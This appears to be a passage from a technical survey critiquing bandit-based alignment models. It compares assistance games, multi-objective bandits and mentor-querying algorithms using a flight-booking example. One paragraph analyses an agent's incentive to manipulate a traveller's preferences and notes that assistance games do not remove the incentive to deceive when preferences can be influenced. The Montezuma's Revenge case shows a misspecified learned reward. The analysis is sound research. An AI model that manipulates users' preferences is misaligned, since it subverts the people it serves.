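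In a bandit alignment problem, the human does nothing until the agent asks. Real travellers cancel bookings and complain unprompted, and if the log contains many such events, the assumption is false. If the assistant ignores the complaints, the regret bound still holds, but the assistant gives up reward to get information it could have taken from them. Recording events wrongly is worse. Suppose the airline confirms 95% of dawn bookings, the traveller cancels half of those, and the log lists the cancellations as refusals. The assistant's estimate of the confirmation rate settles at 47.5% (own calculation), and the bound no longer applies.

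The assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, fixes this by making the human a second player. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which both players see the state and choose an action at each step. Their actions affect the shared reward and the probabilities of the next state. The reward also depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows, so the assistant can learn about $\theta$ by watching the human. For a fixed human policy, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem that active teacher selection also tackles.

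Jeon and Van Roy criticise assistance games because both players know the environment fully, and because the formulation steers practitioners towards solvers that don't scale.

The complaint about the environment is correct for the standard definition, which assumes a known environment. If a modeller adds the outcome probabilities $\phi$ to the state, both players can see them, and if the modeller adds them to $\theta$, the human still knows them. To represent a traveller who doesn't know how often the airline confirms, the modeller has to drop this assumption and hide part of the state from both players, which makes the game partially observable. A bandit alignment problem is a simple special case of such a game, in which the hidden quantities never change and the human's only actions are answers (own derivation).

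Laidlaw and colleagues have a strong reply to concerns about scale. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a human sees the plan of a house and an assistant that can't see it tries to help. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals (houses), compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies, and over 20,000 possible actions. Their algorithm trains a neural network to predict which blocks the house contains and what the human will do next, based on the history. A tree search uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

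With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 200 to 158. An assistant trained with proximal policy optimisation, which learns from rewards without planning, built at most 7% even after several adjustments. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

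This shows that an approximate solver can handle a large assistance game, but it doesn't test the choice that matters most in a bandit alignment problem. The assistant can't ask questions, and it can watch the human without penalty. Identifying one of $10^{400}$ equally likely houses through yes-or-no questions would take at least 1,329 answers (own calculation), whereas here the assistant gets a clue from every block the human places. The rules for placing blocks are also the same in every game, so the result doesn't address the complaint about a known environment.

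### The agent learns about the environment and the human together

Jeon and Van Roy write that exploring the environment and human preferences simultaneously, while accounting for cumulative reward or regret, "had not been addressed prior to this work", which is wrong if taken literally.

Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, describe a multi-objective bandit, in which each pull returns a list of numbers, one per objective. For a service learning where to station ambulances, these might be the response time, the fuel cost and the drivers' stress. The agent doesn't know the average list for each arm or how the user weighs the objectives. It never sees the user's satisfaction, and its regret is the satisfaction lost while it learns. Interactive Thompson Sampling, introduced in 2017, learns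 both the averages and the user's preferences.

The algorithm draws two samples of the arms' averages and the user's weights from its posterior. If the best arm differs between the samples, it prompts the user to compare those two arms. It then pulls the arm that is best under the first sample.

A version of Thompson sampling works here because, unlike in a bandit alignment problem, the agent doesn't have to choose between asking a question and pulling an arm. It does both in the same step, and the regret formula leaves out the questions.

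Earlier work had also let the agent ask a question instead of pulling an arm. The hidden utility bandit, on which Jeon and Van Roy build, already combined such questions with unknown arms and utilities. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024), the agent also chooses between a pull and a question at each step. It has a separate fixed budget for each and only has to name the best arm at the end, so bad pulls along the way don't count against it. The paper's planning algorithm found the best arm more often than methods that asked at fixed intervals. Compared with these works, the remaining new contribution of Jeon and Van Roy's 2024 paper is a proven regret bound that includes the loss from asking.

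The earlier work also suggests a competitor that their experiment left out. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits with Gaussian Process Utility Models*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) report that a successor algorithm's regret and number of questions both grew much more slowly than the number of pulls. If that pattern continued, regret would still be sublinear after subtracting 1 for each question (own derivation).

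Multi-objective bandits are also the better model when arms share features. The sign of shared features is that an answer about one arm helps to predict the answers about others. The agent then has far fewer preferences to learn, as with the shared utilities of a hidden utility bandit. Cao, Shi and Shroff prove in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* that asking the user questions speeds up learning in this kind of model and slows the growth of regret.

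### Mistakes can be recovered from

In a bandit, a bad action wastes at most one step, because the next step offers the same arms with the same rewards. Some real mistakes are permanent, and sublinear regret does not rule them out. If an agent causes damage worth 1,000 at its first step and has a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ afterwards, its total regret is $1{,}000 + \sqrt{T}$, which is still sublinear.

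Information-directed sampling is particularly exposed to the risk of irreparable harm because it pulls arms many times before asking about preferences. In the 16-arm problem, it pulls each arm about 26 times before its first question. If one arm has a 1% chance per pull of causing irreparable harm, there is a 23% chance that the harm occurs before the agent asks anything (own calculation). The risk isn't visible in the log beforehand, so the modeller has to consider the worst possible outcome of each action in advance.

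*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proposes a stricter objective, in which the agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the overall chance is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them.

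Small risks add up because the probabilities for each step are multiplied. Suppose a perfect mentor would always be safe, and the agent's probabilities fall short of the mentor's by a total of $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. Over 10,000 steps, the average risk is 1% per step. This average shrinks as the run gets longer, as sublinear regret requires, but the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ (own calculation). For safety, the total shortfall has to approach zero, not just the average.

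Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that can ask a mentor for help is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, even if the mentor never would. This holds even if the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. The safe action in one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

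With a million steps, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent guesses wrong half the time in those sections. With the payoffs from the proof and its slope parameter set to 1, each wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, so about 450,000 wrong guesses leave a survival chance of roughly 1 in 77,000 (own calculation).

Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm mostly follows the policies that have matched the mentor so far, and it asks the mentor when a situation is unlike any in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. Its total regret and its rate of asking approach zero.

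They may do so very slowly. If a single number describes each situation, the bounds for a million steps are about 0.01 for the regret and 100,000 for the questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, they are about 0.52 and 720,000 (own calculation). An agent with these figures would ask on 72% of its steps, so it would not be close to self-sufficient.

### Preferences stay fixed

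The agent counts an answer from ten years ago the same as one from yesterday, so its estimate adjusts slowly if the traveller's tastes change. Suppose the agent has asked about a flight 100 times and heard "yes" 90 times, and then the traveller's chance of saying "yes" drops from 90% to 10%. It takes another 100 answers for the estimate to fall to 50% (own calculation).

If preferences have changed, recent answers to a repeated question should differ from older ones by more than chance would explain. A good agent for fixed preferences will be slow to collect those recent answers because it almost stops asking questions. If the number of questions it has asked grows like the square root of the number of steps, doubling that number takes four times as many steps, so a change at step 10,000 could go uncorrected until about step 40,000 (own calculation).

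If preferences keep changing at a steady rate, no policy can have sublinear regret against a benchmark that always knows the current best arm, because the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or spend a steady share of its time on the wrong arm. Suppose the best flight changes once every 10,000 steps on average, booking the wrong one loses 0.4, and asking a question loses 1.5 but reveals the current preference. An agent that asks every $m$ steps loses $1.5/m$ per step on questions. It notices a change after $m/2$ steps on average, so it also loses $0.00002m$ per step on wrong bookings. The total loss is lowest when the agent asks about every 274 steps, at 0.011 per step, or 11,000 over a million steps (own calculation). Asking on a fixed schedule is therefore sensible here, although it fails when preferences are constant.

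The designer can repair the model by treating $\theta$ as a hidden state that drifts, or by giving old answers less weight. Reymond and colleagues allow each answer to be wrong with a small probability, which is meant to cover both mistakes and changes of preference. But their formula weights all answers equally, so after a lasting change the agent would still need new answers to offset the old ones one by one (own derivation).

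A change in preferences is more serious if the agent can cause it. In the worked example, the flight with the hot meal has $\phi_1 = 0.9$ and the traveller has $\theta_1 = 0.3$, so the mean reward is 0.34. If enough hot meals would raise the traveller's $\theta_1$ to 0.9, the mean reward would rise to 0.82, the same as for the best flight (own calculation). An agent that knew this could do as well by changing the traveller's preferences as by booking the best flight.

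Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on what the human wants and not on the feedback they give. The same argument applies to bandit alignment problems, but only when the agent can't influence $\theta$. If it can, regret is undefined until the designer decides whether the traveller's original or later preferences count. The designer still has to decide this when using a Markov decision process, which can represent the influence because its actions can change the state.

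### All the answers come from people who want the same thing

An agent that serves a group usually pools everyone's answers. In the beta-Bernoulli problem, it can still find the arm with the highest average reward if it asks a random member of the group each time. It learns the group's average $\theta_a$ this way, which is enough because the mean reward is a linear function of $\theta_a$ (own derivation).

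An agent that has no further regret by the usual definition may still serve individuals badly. Suppose arm 1's outcome always occurs, 60% of travellers always want it, and the others never do. Arm 2 gives everyone a reward of 0.5. The agent gives everyone arm 1, for an average reward of 0.6. If it knew which traveller it was serving, it could average 0.8 (own calculation).

With comparisons, pooling can lead to the wrong choice even for the group as a whole. Suppose 60% of people think item X is better than item Y by 2, and 40% think Y is better by 5. On average, Y is better by 0.8. If everyone answers by the Boltzmann formula with an accuracy of 1, X wins 53% of the comparisons, because a comparison records which item a person picks but not how strongly they prefer it. An agent that assumes a single set of utilities estimates that X is better by 0.12, and it becomes more certain with more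 answers (own calculation). If the agent then keeps choosing X, its regret grows linearly.

To detect differences in people's preferences, the designer has to record who gave each answer and ask the same person the same question again. If individuals are consistent but differ from one another, their disagreements aren't mistakes. The designer can then give each person or group a separate $\theta$, linked through the prior so that the agent doesn't start afresh with each one. The designer must still choose a rule for combining their interests.

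### Answers mean what the model assumes

In the beta-Bernoulli problem, a "yes" about an arm means that the human wants its outcome. When the assistant asks about flight 3, the one that is occasionally stuck overnight, the model assumes that the traveller is thinking about a night at the airport. A traveller who knows the airline may instead consider whether the flight is a good choice overall. Suppose they say "yes" with a probability equal to the flight's true mean reward, and the agent takes this probability for $\theta_a$. With plenty of data, it reaches these estimates (own calculation):

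| Flight | $\phi_a$ | True $\theta_a$ | Share of "yes" answers (true mean reward) | Agent's estimate of the mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hot meal) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.372 |
| 2 (early landing) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.512 |
| 3 (night at the airport) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.244 |

The traveller says "yes" to flight 3 most often because it rarely leaves them stuck at the airport overnight. The agent infers that the traveller likes such nights, so it ranks flight 3 last. It books flight 2 and loses 0.26 per step, or 260,000 over a million steps.

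More questions of the same kind only make the mistaken estimates more precise. After 100 answers about each flight, and with $\phi$ known, the estimates for flights 2 and 3 differ by about eight standard errors (own calculation). The designer can't detect the error from the log either, because the model allows any share of "yes" answers for each flight. The designer needs another kind of question, such as whether the traveller would like a night at the airport. The traveller would say "yes" to that question 10% of the time, compared with 82% for flight 3.

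Once the designer knows what the answers mean, the correction is simple. If $p$ is the share of "yes" answers and the traveller's beliefs about the outcomes are correct, then

$$\theta_a = \frac{p + \phi_a - 1}{2\phi_a - 1}.$$

For flight 3 this gives $(0.82 + 0.1 - 1)/(0.2 - 1) = 0.1$, the true value (own derivation). The formula fails at $\phi_a = 1/2$, where preferences don't affect the mean reward. If the traveller's beliefs about $\phi_a$ are wrong, the agent has to use the believed value in the formula instead of the true one, so it needs a model of what the traveller expects.

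Van Roy discusses the same confusion between means and ends in settings where actions have later consequences. A person choosing between two cars considers how well each will age, so the choice reflects expected future rewards as well as immediate ones. A learner that doesn't account for this estimates a blend, $(1-\beta)r + \beta V_*$, where $r$ is the true reward of a state, $V_*$ measures the future reward it leads to, and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. In his example with three states, including a stepping stone and a goal, any fixed $\beta$ above zero produces the worst possible average reward if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

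In one real case, researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to get to a key, so people presumably favoured clips of climbing, and the trained agent stopped at the top of the ladder. The standard model explains each choice by the rewards within the clips. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed an alternative that also counts the value of the position in which each clip ends. It learns rewards and values separately from the same choices.

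A wrong assumption about the form of preferences can be just as damaging. Roijers and colleagues tested Interactive Thompson Sampling with a user who wanted a balance between objectives, although the algorithm assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of them. The test had two objectives and five arms, and the user's satisfaction was 6.25 times the product of an arm's two average rewards. The best arm had averages of (0.4, 0.4) and a satisfaction of 1. The main alternatives, at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), had 0.5625.

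No weighted sum can favour the balanced arm. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced arm always scores 0.4, while the two rivals' scores average 0.5, so at least one rival scores higher. An agent that only chooses the rivals loses 0.4375 per step, whatever feedback the user gives (own calculation). In the simulation, Interactive Thompson Sampling failed to achieve sublinear regret, but the successor algorithm, which allows any satisfaction function that rises with each objective, did achieve it.

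The Boltzmann formula may also describe people poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders with recordings of real people. A reward-maximising model with added randomness, which approximates Boltzmann behaviour, predicted people's actions far worse than models trained to imitate them, with a cross-entropy of about 12 compared with about 2 (lower is better). It also completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation and planning. Long building sessions differ from single comparisons, so these results don't refute the formula for teachers' answers, but they are a reason to fit the answer model to recorded answers before relying on it.

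Methods that tolerate occasional bad answers don't solve the problem. Cao and colleagues' robust estimator is close to optimal when corrupted answers are rare, but in the flight example the agent misinterprets every answer about flight 3.

### Actions have no lasting effects

A bandit model assumes that the agent's actions don't change the choice it faces at later steps. Suppose a dawn flight is worth 1 to a rested traveller but only 0.2 to one who also flew at dawn on the previous trip, and a midday flight is always worth 0.5. Always booking dawn earns about 0.2 per trip, always booking midday earns 0.5, and alternating earns 0.75. An agent that always books midday has no regret against the best single action, yet it earns 0.25 less per trip than alternating, the best plan (own calculation). The designer can detect this mismatch by checking whether outcomes or answers depend on the agent's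 previous action.

If conditions change but the agent doesn't cause the change, as with the seasons, a contextual bandit is enough. In this model, the agent sees the current conditions before it chooses. A Markov decision process is necessary when the agent's actions affect what it can do or earn later. It adds a state to the model, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state.

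Lasting effects also make permanent mistakes possible. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). Without outside information, it can only guess. Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that someone resets it regularly, as in the episodes of Qi and colleagues' agent. Other work compares the agent only with what was still possible from the state it had reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell accumulates no further regret, because all its actions there are equally bad.

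Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and may end up in a better one. Under assumptions like those of the 2024 paper, they prove that an agent can have sublinear regret while asking a sublinear number of questions, even with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. They count questions separately from regret, but deducting 1 from the reward for each question would still leave total regret sublinear (own derivation).

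This guarantee requires more from the human than a bandit alignment problem does. The mentor demonstrates what to do, so the mentor's knowledge of the environment limits how good the agent's results can be. A traveller who knows what they like, but not which flights get stuck overnight, can answer questions about preferences but would make a poor mentor.
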